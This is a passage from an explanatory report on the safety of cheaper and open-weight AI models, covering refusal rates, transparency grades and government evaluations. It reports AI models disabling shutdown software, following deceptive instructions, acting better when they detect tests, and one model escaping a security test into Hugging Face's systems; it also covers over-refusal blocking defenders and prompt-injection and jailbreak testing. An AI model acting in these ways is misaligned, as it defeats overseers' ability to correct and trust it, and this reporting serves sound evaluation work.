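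Even so, some deployers will be slow to switch. According to Anthropic's developer reference page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the new model returns an error if a request changes certain settings, including the one that controls how random the answers are. A charity whose volunteer programmer has left might reasonably stay with an older version that works. By contrast, users of Anthropic's own app can select the new model on every plan, according to its product page, also titled *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Anthropic will keep Haiku 5.5 available until at least October 2027. If the company again waits a year before replacing the model, deployers on the cheapest tier will miss any improvements in safety training during that time.

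### What OpenAI publishes about its smaller models

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of three models for developers, without a system card. OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

This makes sense if system cards are meant to warn the world about new dangers, since a model that can do nothing its predecessors couldn't is unlikely to introduce any. But deployers also use system cards to decide whether a model suits their users. A company building a support line needs to know how a model responds to someone who mentions suicide, whether or not a more capable model exists. The people who most needed a system card for GPT-4.1 were its main customers, because OpenAI initially offered the model only to developers.

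OpenAI has documented its smaller models more fully since then. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, put results for the smaller versions in an appendix. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, covered Sol, Terra and Luna together. OpenAI also published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant, part of the line of models that gives quick answers in ChatGPT. This was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and the company added safeguards for both areas.

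Something similar happened at Anthropic, where Haiku 5.5 needed the stricter weapons protections that Haiku 4.5 had not. Cheaper models have become capable enough to cross thresholds that companies drew up with their flagships in mind, and they receive more safeguards when they do. Users of cheaper models benefit only as a side effect. Under the same rules, a model that stayed below the thresholds would get none of these extra safeguards, even if hundreds of millions of people used it.

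The clearest published comparison of OpenAI's tiers comes from Anthropic, which tested them alongside Opus 5 in July 2026 for resistance to hidden instructions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive model, 30.4 percent against Terra, and 43.9 percent against Luna, the cheapest, which free users received the following month. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but it built the benchmark with Gray Swan, other developers, and the UK and US government institutes that test AI models. It also tested OpenAI's models as the public gets them, possibly with extra safeguards, and tested its own without any.

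These rates describe past products, but they still show that, for this kind of attack, a customer could gain more safety by changing developers than by paying for a higher tier. Haiku 5.5, which costs the same as GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, scored 7.1 percent in October, compared with 20.0 percent for the flagship that OpenAI was selling in July.

Independent rankings have done little to make companies document their cheap models. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its first edition (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten companies on 100 indicators of openness, including indicators on training data, known risks and the regions where people used the model. It scored each company on its flagship model (GPT-4 for OpenAI, PaLM 2 for Google and Llama 2 for Meta), so a developer could earn a good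 score while publishing very little about its cheapest model. Even for the flagships, the researchers found that no company disclosed much about how many people used the model or how people harmed by it could seek redress.

### Outside the company's own app

The same model can give different answers in a deployer's service than in its developer's app. The app includes a system prompt, which gives the model instructions on how to behave. A deployer that connects through the API starts without one and has to write its own. Anthropic runs some tests both with the app's system prompt and through the API without any system prompt.

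| Test | Model | API, no instructions | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats opposing political requests alike | Sonnet 5 | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| Treats opposing political requests alike | Sonnet 5.5 | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Acknowledges other points of view | Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Responds properly throughout a conversation about elections | Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Responds properly throughout a conversation about elections | Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |

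The app's instructions helped a great deal on some measures and very little on others. For Sonnet, most of the difference in even-handedness with and without the instructions disappeared between versions 5 and 5.5, because the newer model behaved well without them. In the election conversations, both Haiku models did slightly worse in the app. By contrast, Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse in long conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt.

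Deployers have most reason to worry about mental health. When Anthropic finds a fault shortly before a release, it often fixes it by editing the app's system prompt, which is much faster than retraining the model. Before launching Fable 5.1, for instance, it found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. It added an instruction against describing self-harm as effective, which partly solved the problem in the app, and encouraged API developers to add similar safeguards. Haiku 5.5 also has weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and Anthropic advises API developers to add their own protections.

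The app's instructions also correct a fact by telling Claude to direct people with signs of an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of another organisation's line, which has closed. A deployer that doesn't know about the closure could give its users a number that nobody answers. Both organisations are American, so a service in Lagos or Dhaka would have to find a local helpline anyway.

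Protections outside the model can matter more than which tier a deployer chooses. In 2025 Anthropic tested how often its models refused malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, with and without additional safety measures. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4 percent without them and 99.2 percent with them, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 66.9 percent without them and 95.5 percent with them. The measures added almost 30 percentage points to each model's refusal rate, but the two models never differed by more than four points. Haiku 3.5 gained only about ten points, so older models may benefit less from the same protections.

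A deployer that uses the API keeps some safeguards. Anthropic describes its filters against chemical and biological weapons as part of how it deploys Haiku 5.5, and does not suggest that they are limited to the app. Tests that give the model no instructions are also close to the worst case, since most deployers write at least a few lines about what their service is for, though these lines are less likely to cover eating disorders than opening hours or tone of voice.

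Deployers can also copy some of what they are missing, because Anthropic publishes the system prompt that Haiku 5.5 uses in its app. The main obstacle is cost, since the deployer pays for the added instructions with every request. For a charity that answers a million text messages a month, an extra 1,000 tokens of instructions per message would add about $100 to the $150 it might otherwise spend on Haiku 5.5, though Anthropic discounts repeated text. Deployers can't copy the app's monitoring in the same way. To spot users who are in danger or are misusing the service over many conversations, they would need their own software and someone to act on its warnings.

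## What safety work comes with open-weight models?

People who download a model depend heavily on the safety work its developer did before release, because the developer can do little for them afterwards. Many developers publish almost nothing about that work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety test results for 31 of them (3.6 percent), and only nine had them by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

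The count dates from a time when few developers anywhere published safety results, so it may understate current practice. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Chinese rules, for example, require security assessments before some public launches, but people who download a Chinese model are unlikely to see what its developer told regulators.

### What developers report at release

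The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition lists which dangerous-capability tests each company reported for its flagship model. These tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. The table shows the seven graded companies that have released well-known downloadable models. The Index did not include Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

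| Company | Downloadable family | Model graded | Biology and chemistry tests | Hacking tests | Overall score (A = 4, F = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | GPT-5.5 | reported | reported | 2.28 |
| Google | Gemma | Gemini 3.1 Pro | reported | reported | 2.01 |
| Meta | Llama | Muse Spark | reported | reported | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | GLM | GLM-5 | no details | one score, given as a sign of skill | 0.88 |
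| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen 3.5 Max | none | none | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4 | none | none | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | none | none | 0.33 |

The three American companies scored much better, but the Institute graded them on models from different families than the ones people can download. Their scores are therefore poor evidence about gpt-oss, Gemma or Llama.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in August 2025. To find out how dangerous an outsider could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, it retrained a copy on biology and cybersecurity data so that it would no longer refuse. The copy stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, and three outside expert groups reviewed the method. This kind of test suits an open model well because anyone can retrain the weights. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment on the smaller gpt-oss-20b,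 but it published refusal results for both sizes.

Google tested Gemma 3, also from 2025, less extensively. It used multiple-choice questions to test the models' knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and concluded that this knowledge was low. Google reported this result for the whole family, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, without scores for each size.

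Z.ai did more safety work on GLM-5.3 than on its earlier models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks and used the delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, though it can hardly enforce that restriction outside its own service, on copies that others run.

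### How the Index arrives at its grades

The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall score.

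The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose, and it acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tested thoroughly in private would look much like one that tested nothing. This matters most for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which publish little and did not answer the Institute's survey. Companies also earn credit on the Index for some things that have no direct effect on users, such as answering the survey or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

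One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from disabling safeguards through further training. This puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage, because a company that gives away its weights has few ways to do that. Even so, open-weight developers don't always get lower grades than closed ones. On current harms, which includes results on safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-minus, while Meta got a D-minus and Elon Musk's xAI failed. The experts found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected, and credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

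The Index covers only flagship models, which is its main weakness for someone choosing a small model to run on a laptop. DeepSeek's score is for V4, and even the lower tier of V4 is far too big for an ordinary laptop. Alibaba's score is for Qwen 3.5 Max, the top of a range that also includes models small enough for a phone.

### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests on several of the largest open models. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, which has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

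CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detail on safeguards. CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known techniques for getting around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) but had no openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its compliance is a weakness if the user is a criminal, but security researchers do the same work for legitimate reasons.

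GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI scored whether the answers complied with the request and how much detail they gave, but not whether they were correct, so a detailed but incorrect answer could count against the model.

For an ordinary business or charity, the most relevant result is how well GLM-5.2 resisted hidden instructions. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked. When CAISI used software to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had published no results on hidden instructions or refusals.

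In these tests, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers might add in their own apps. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. The comparison is fair for a deployer deciding whether to download GLM-5.2 or pay for access to Claude, but less fair as a judgement of Z.ai's own chatbot, which CAISI did not test.

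CAISI and AISI also measured how capable open models are, since a more capable model is more useful to everyone, including criminals. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the results with a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

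By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some private ones that developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro did notably worse on these, scoring 46 percent on a set of reasoning puzzles where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The evaluation did not cover refusals or other safeguards.

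AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also had the models attack a simulated company network. It concluded that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

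| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | April | June | July |
| Overall capability similar to | GPT-5, 8 months older | GPT-5.2, 6 months older | not measured |
| Score for developing exploits | no result | 24% | 32% |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | step 11 | step 17 |
| Safeguards during hacking tests | occasional refusals | no refusals in 10 exploit tasks | did not prevent attempts |

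*Compiled from the three CAISI and AISI evaluations and their joint assessment.*

The most capable American models reached step 28.5 of the network attack on average, and the best of them completed it in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's success shows only that it could break into a small, poorly protected organisation, as many clinics and local charities probably are, once someone had given it a way in.

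The narrowing gap matters more because open-weight models cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker using V4 Pro would not get as far, but could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

### Whose interests the testers serve

CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the renamed centre's tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Policy campaigns have also drawn on its findings. A Just Security article counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open models since January 2025 and uses them to argue that the United States should act directly to "degrade China's AI developers".

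Still, CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese companies. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in the world at its release, and found that the model resisted every public hijacking attack. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek's more expensive, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. But the following spring it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

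The choice of which models to assess may introduce more bias than the scoring does. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, but no report devoted to gpt-oss or Gemma. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about the shortcomings of Chinese open models, but much less about whether an American one would be safer.

A Chinese AI-safety group also found faults in DeepSeek's latest model when it tested the model in October, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

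All of these tests may somewhat overstate the models' safety, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, could tell when they were being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Claude and GPT models have the same tendency, so this is a reason to distrust good scores in general, not just those of Chinese models.

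The tests also leave out the small models that matter most to people with cheap phones. Governments have understandably started with the models that could do the most damage if misused. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, which makes it even bigger than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A report on Kimi K3 doesn't help a health worker who runs a 2-billion-parameter model offline.

### What changes after a download

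AISI points out that once developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The safety tuning stays in the weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily.

Whoever runs an open-weight model is responsible for its safety work. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists this work as access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and enforcing rules on use. A bank has staff for this, but a school that installs a free model on its own server probably doesn't, and may not know that the developer's app included protections that the school's copy lacks.

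Developers also can't force updates to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If Z.ai discovered that GLM-5.2 gave dangerous advice about a medicine, it could publish a corrected version, but it would not know who was still running the old one.

For some users this permanence is an advantage. AISI describes open models as a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, which no government could have done to a model that people had already downloaded.

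People also change the copies they share. One person may retrain a model on farming advice in Swahili, and another may compress the result so that it runs on an old laptop. The original developer's tests don't cover either version, because both steps alter the parameters and can weaken the safety tuning. If the licence is permissive, neither person needs the developer's approval, and nobody makes them test the result or record their changes.

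This makes modified copies very hard to count. Sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models, can show how many versions users have uploaded, but not how many exist on private machines. A count of uploads would also mix abandoned experiments with models that serve thousands of people. Hobbyists and small firms are unlikely to document their versions much better than the large Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count, which had far more staff and money for testing.

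A modified copy can also be safer than the original. UlizaLlama, the Swahili model for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, comes with a human help desk, which Meta's original Llama lacks. A copy's safety depends heavily on who adapted it and why.

### The case for openness

Defenders of open weights argue that outsiders can examine a model instead of trusting its developer. CAISI's work supports this argument. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran every test it wanted on its own machines, without needing Z.ai's cooperation. It tested Kimi K3 before the weights were public, and the way the model was hosted limited it to a selection of tests. Openness is one reason so much is known about these models' faults.

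Open models can also help when a closed model's safeguards block legitimate work. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in summer 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it successfully used a Chinese open model instead. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, cites the incident as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. The incident does show that refusals can hurt defenders, but it is one case, and a model that would analyse the malicious code would have been just as useful to an attacker.

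Another argument is that withholding weights in one country achieves little when developers elsewhere release them. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, and questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Open models are therefore likely to remain available, but developers are still responsible for testing the ones they release.

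The argument most relevant to poorer users is about access. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, writes that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. This is true of most subscriptions and of developer accounts, but ChatGPT and other chatbots have free plans that need no card. The requirement is a bigger obstacle for a programmer in a low-income country who wants to build a service than for someone who just wants to ask a chatbot a question.

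Gladstein's stronger point is about privacy. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends those plans to a company, and a government may be able to force the company to hand them over. If she runs a model on her own laptop, the plans never leave it. Gladstein has seen this need first-hand while helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, though he also advocates for the technology.

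The protection applies only to people who run the model themselves. Someone who uses DeepSeek's free chatbot sends messages to a company, just as a ChatGPT user does, even though DeepSeek's weights are open. Gladstein concedes that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to be the personal assistants activists need. A more capable model requires a good computer or a rented server, which many of the people he has in mind cannot afford.

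An open model can also come with built-in censorship. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, according to Digital Watch. People with the skills and hardware can retrain a downloaded model to remove such a bias, which no user of a closed model can do. A dissident without those skills and hardware has to use someone else's retrained copy and needs a reason to trust whoever made it.

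## Do small models answer harmful requests more often?

Some do, but size is a poor guide to which ones. Two studies from 2025 gave small models a bad reputation. One found that 38.1 percent of the small models it tested answered more than half of the harmful requests they received, even when the requests were worded plainly. Newer tests, which cover a much wider range of sizes, mostly show that who developed a model, and when, predicts its refusals better than its parameter count does.

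### The two studies from 2025

The 38.1 percent figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested 63 models of up to 7 billion parameters on 70 questions in 14 risk categories. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or harmful, and 24 of the models gave harmful answers more than 50 percent of the time.

These 24 models were unrepresentative of small models as a whole. Twenty-two came from seven families, including TinyLlama, SmolLM and Dolly, and six were successive versions of TinyLlama. Counting only the final TinyLlama would lower the share from 38 to 33 percent. None of the 24 came from Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi or Meta's Llama 3.2 family, and they included just one of the 13 models in Alibaba's Qwen family.

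The questions also included some that few people would call dangerous. Five of the 14 categories covered legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations, political lobbying and government decisions, which AI companies' usage policies restricted. A model that answered every question in these five categories and refused all the others would have a harmful-answer rate of 36 percent. A model with a rate above 50 percent must therefore have answered at least 11 questions in other categories, such as fraud, malware and physical harm.

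Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, gave 13 small models harmful questions from five public collections. Most of the models usually refused. The Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen models generally gave harmful answers around 10 percent of the time or less, comparable to the larger models in the study. TinyLlama, MobileLlama and MobiLlama did badly, as all three families had in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies therefore agree quite well about which models are weak, but their overall results differ, largely because Wang and colleagues included many more models from weak families.

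Small models did look worse than large ones when Yi and colleagues used prompts designed to defeat refusals. But the study included only three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all three were Llama models or built on one. The difference may therefore reflect Meta's training as much as model size.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Two newer studies allow comparisons within a model family, which remove most of the differences between developers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and collected more than seven million answers. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new harmful requests from records of real AI incidents, so that models could not have seen the requests in training. The table shows harmful-answer rates for some of the same-family pairs.

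| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135M: 48.6% | 1.7B: 71.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| H2O-Danube3 | 500M: 62.9% | 4B: 48.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 12.9% | 7B: 25.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B: 0.2% | 72B: 0.0% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 7B: 29.7% | 32B: 15.7% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 8B: 0.5% | 70B: 4.4% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
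| Gemma 3 | 1B: 6.2% | 27B: 14.5% | Deniz and colleagues |

*M = million parameters, B = billion.*

The larger model was sometimes safer and sometimes less safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may follow instructions better, including harmful ones. Deniz and colleagues noticed that the larger Gemma 3 model tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then give the harmful answer in full.

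Qwen 2.5 7B appears twice in the table, with a rate of 25.7 percent in one study and 0.2 percent in the other. The studies used different questions and judges, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

Of these studies, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Huawei, covered the widest range of sizes. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and found no general relation between size and safety. Larger models did worse in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, and better in the Gemma family. (Deniz and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models did worse, but they included the 1-billion-parameter version, which the Huawei researchers didn't test.) The safest of the 32 models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was safer than the larger 120-billion-parameter version.

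This ranking uses each model's worst results under prompts designed to defeat refusals. It is a fair test of how well a model withstands a determined attacker, but it doesn't predict how the model responds to plain harmful requests. Given plain requests, gpt-oss-120b refused almost perfectly on three of the five tests. The study also leaves out models below 3 billion parameters, which are the most likely to run on a cheap phone.

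d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fill part of that gap. They gave 137 plain harmful requests to four models of roughly 1 billion parameters, three times each. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gave harmful answers 2.9 percent of the time, Llama 3.2 1B 5.6 percent, Gemma 3 1B 29.2 percent and Qwen3.5 0.8B 46.7 percent. Knowing that a model has about a billion parameters would have told a buyer almost nothing about how it would do.

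### Developer and release date

The differences between developers are much larger than most of the differences between sizes. Among the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, harmful-answer rates ran from zero for Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Falcon 3 to 29.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 7B. DeepSeek made that last model by retraining one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on answers from its own flagship, and Alibaba's version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.2 percent. So two developers got very different results from networks of the same size and design. (Li and colleagues also found that this kind of distillation generally weakened safety.)

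Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them, across both sizes and generations. But they had only a few generations of each family, and their statistical test could not rule out chance. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing more families. They ranked gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 as the safest, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS, an old Mistral model and the distilled DeepSeek models as the most vulnerable. The ranking doesn't look like corporate favouritism, since Huawei's own openPangu model did worse than a Llama model released more than a year earlier.

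Release date matters mainly among models from the same developer. In Li and colleagues' tests, Mistral's December 2025 model had a harmful-answer rate 40.2 percent lower than its September 2023 model, though it was also twice the size. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded safely to 68.0 percent of Deniz and colleagues' new requests, and the later GPT-5 to 96.9 percent. But a buyer who picked the newest small model could do badly. Qwen3.5 0.8B was the newest of the four models in *SafeTune*, and it did much worse than the Llama model that people might choose instead.

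Whether Google's models appear to have become safer depends on the test. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, measured without filters. On a public leaderboard of fixed tests, the score also rose, from 92.2 for Gemma 3 27B to 97.3 for Gemma 4 31B. But on Deniz and colleagues' new requests, the score fell from 85.5 to 80.0. Google may have improved the models on the kinds of request it tests for but not on unfamiliar ones.

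Some studies do find that larger models are safer. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese conversations about medical ethics, this was true in all five model series compared. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models became safer with size, but warns that further growth can make a model assist too readily. In *MME-Safety* (2026), which uses images as well as text, larger Qwen3VL models gave harmful answers less often, though there was little further improvement between 32 and 235 billion parameters. These results suggest that size can matter, but they don't show that a small model from one developer will be less safe than a large model from another.

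Size may matter a great deal for Qwen3.5. The 27-billion-parameter version responded unsafely to 0.9 percent of Deniz and colleagues' requests, while the 0.8-billion-parameter version did so 46.7 percent of the time in *SafeTune*. The tests were different, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Whatever the cause, a good result for a developer's mid-sized model doesn't show that the version small enough for a phone is safe.

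*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open models, each from a different developer, and found that the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the safest and the smallest, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, was the least safe. This is consistent with larger models being safer, but the study does not attribute the ranking to size. The models also differed in training data and safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

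### Commercial models given plain requests

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models. One of their tests was AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. With plain requests, harmful-answer rates were very low at both ends of the price range:

| Model | Place in developer's range | Harmful-answer rate | Unsafe answers out of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | cheaper | 0.77% | 4 |
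| Gemini 3 Pro | more expensive | 1.54% | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | cheaper | 1.73% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | more expensive | 0.19% | 1 |

Google's cheaper model answered harmful requests half as often as its flagship, while OpenAI's answered them nine times as often as its flagship. The Google difference amounts to four answers and could easily be chance. The OpenAI difference is less likely to be chance, but GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the comparison mixes the effect of tier with almost a year and a half of progress in safety training. Google and OpenAI don't publish parameter counts for these models, so the figures compare tiers rather than sizes.

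On a second public test, with 200 harmful questions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers, Gemini 3 Pro gave two and GPT-4o-mini gave three. An ordinary user of any of the four would very rarely get a harmful answer to questions like these. This fits Anthropic's own results, in which Haiku refused about as reliably as the larger Claude models.

These low rates may make the models look safer than they are. AdvBench dates from 2023, and a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. Deniz and colleagues found that Gemini 3 scored 93.1 on the fixed leaderboard but responded safely to only 55.5 percent of their new requests, a lower rate than the tiny Gemma 3 1B. They chose requests that separated strong models from weak ones, so their rates are not typical of ordinary use either. The results still show that a high score on an old test is weak evidence of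 how safely a model will respond to new requests, and that models from one developer can differ widely.

### What a harmful-answer rate can miss

Most of these studies use one AI model to judge another's answers. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The judges agreed almost perfectly on which legitimate requests a model had refused (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on which answers were harmful (0.356). On one test, the first judge rated 0.11 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful, and the second rated 1.12 percent harmful. That tenfold difference is larger than many of the differences between models that people cite as evidence about the effect of size. The judges disagreed most about answers that included a disclaimer or gave only indirect help.

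Li and colleagues took a majority vote of nine verdicts on each answer because their judge was inconsistent. In one example, it labelled the same refusal unsafe about one time in ten. Voting removes most random errors, but it doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time.

Researchers also have to decide which part of a response the judge should assess. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content. On one of their tests, when the models answered directly, 8.8 percent of Qwen3 8B's responses were unsafe, compared with 7.0 percent of Qwen3 32B's. When the models reasoned first, the rates rose to 15.6 percent for the 8B model and 21.9 percent for the 32B model, so the smaller model looked safer.

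Harmful answers can also be useless. Wang and colleagues found a lot of repetition in the harmful answers from the weakest model families. One TinyLlama model, asked how to hurt people, repeated a single obvious suggestion. d'Aloisio and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, which helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 1.5B's rate of harmful answers was 2.9 percent in their study but 27.1 percent in Wang and colleagues'. This stricter definition suits a concern about criminals, who need working instructions, better than a concern about people in distress, since a repetitive answer that encourages self-harm can still hurt someone.

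A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that take actions with software tools, pairs each harmful task, such as requesting a bribe, with a similar harmless one, such as paying an authorised invoice. Thirty models completed only 82.8 percent of the harmless tasks. A test with harmful tasks alone would have counted similar failures as safe behaviour. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found the same problem in a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B. When it took no action on harmful requests in Lao, only 22.2 percent of its replies were refusals. In the rest, it misunderstood the request, failed to produce a proper answer or avoided the language.

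Frequent refusal also doesn't show that a model is safe. Across Al Hasan and Biswas's 21 models, the rate of answering harmful requests had almost no correlation with the rate of refusing legitimate ones (−0.032). Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7 percent of legitimate requests on one test but answered 11.7 percent of harmful ones. Both rates were below 1 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. All the prompts were in English, so the study doesn't show how Airavata responds to people who write in an Indian language.

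### Other parts of alignment

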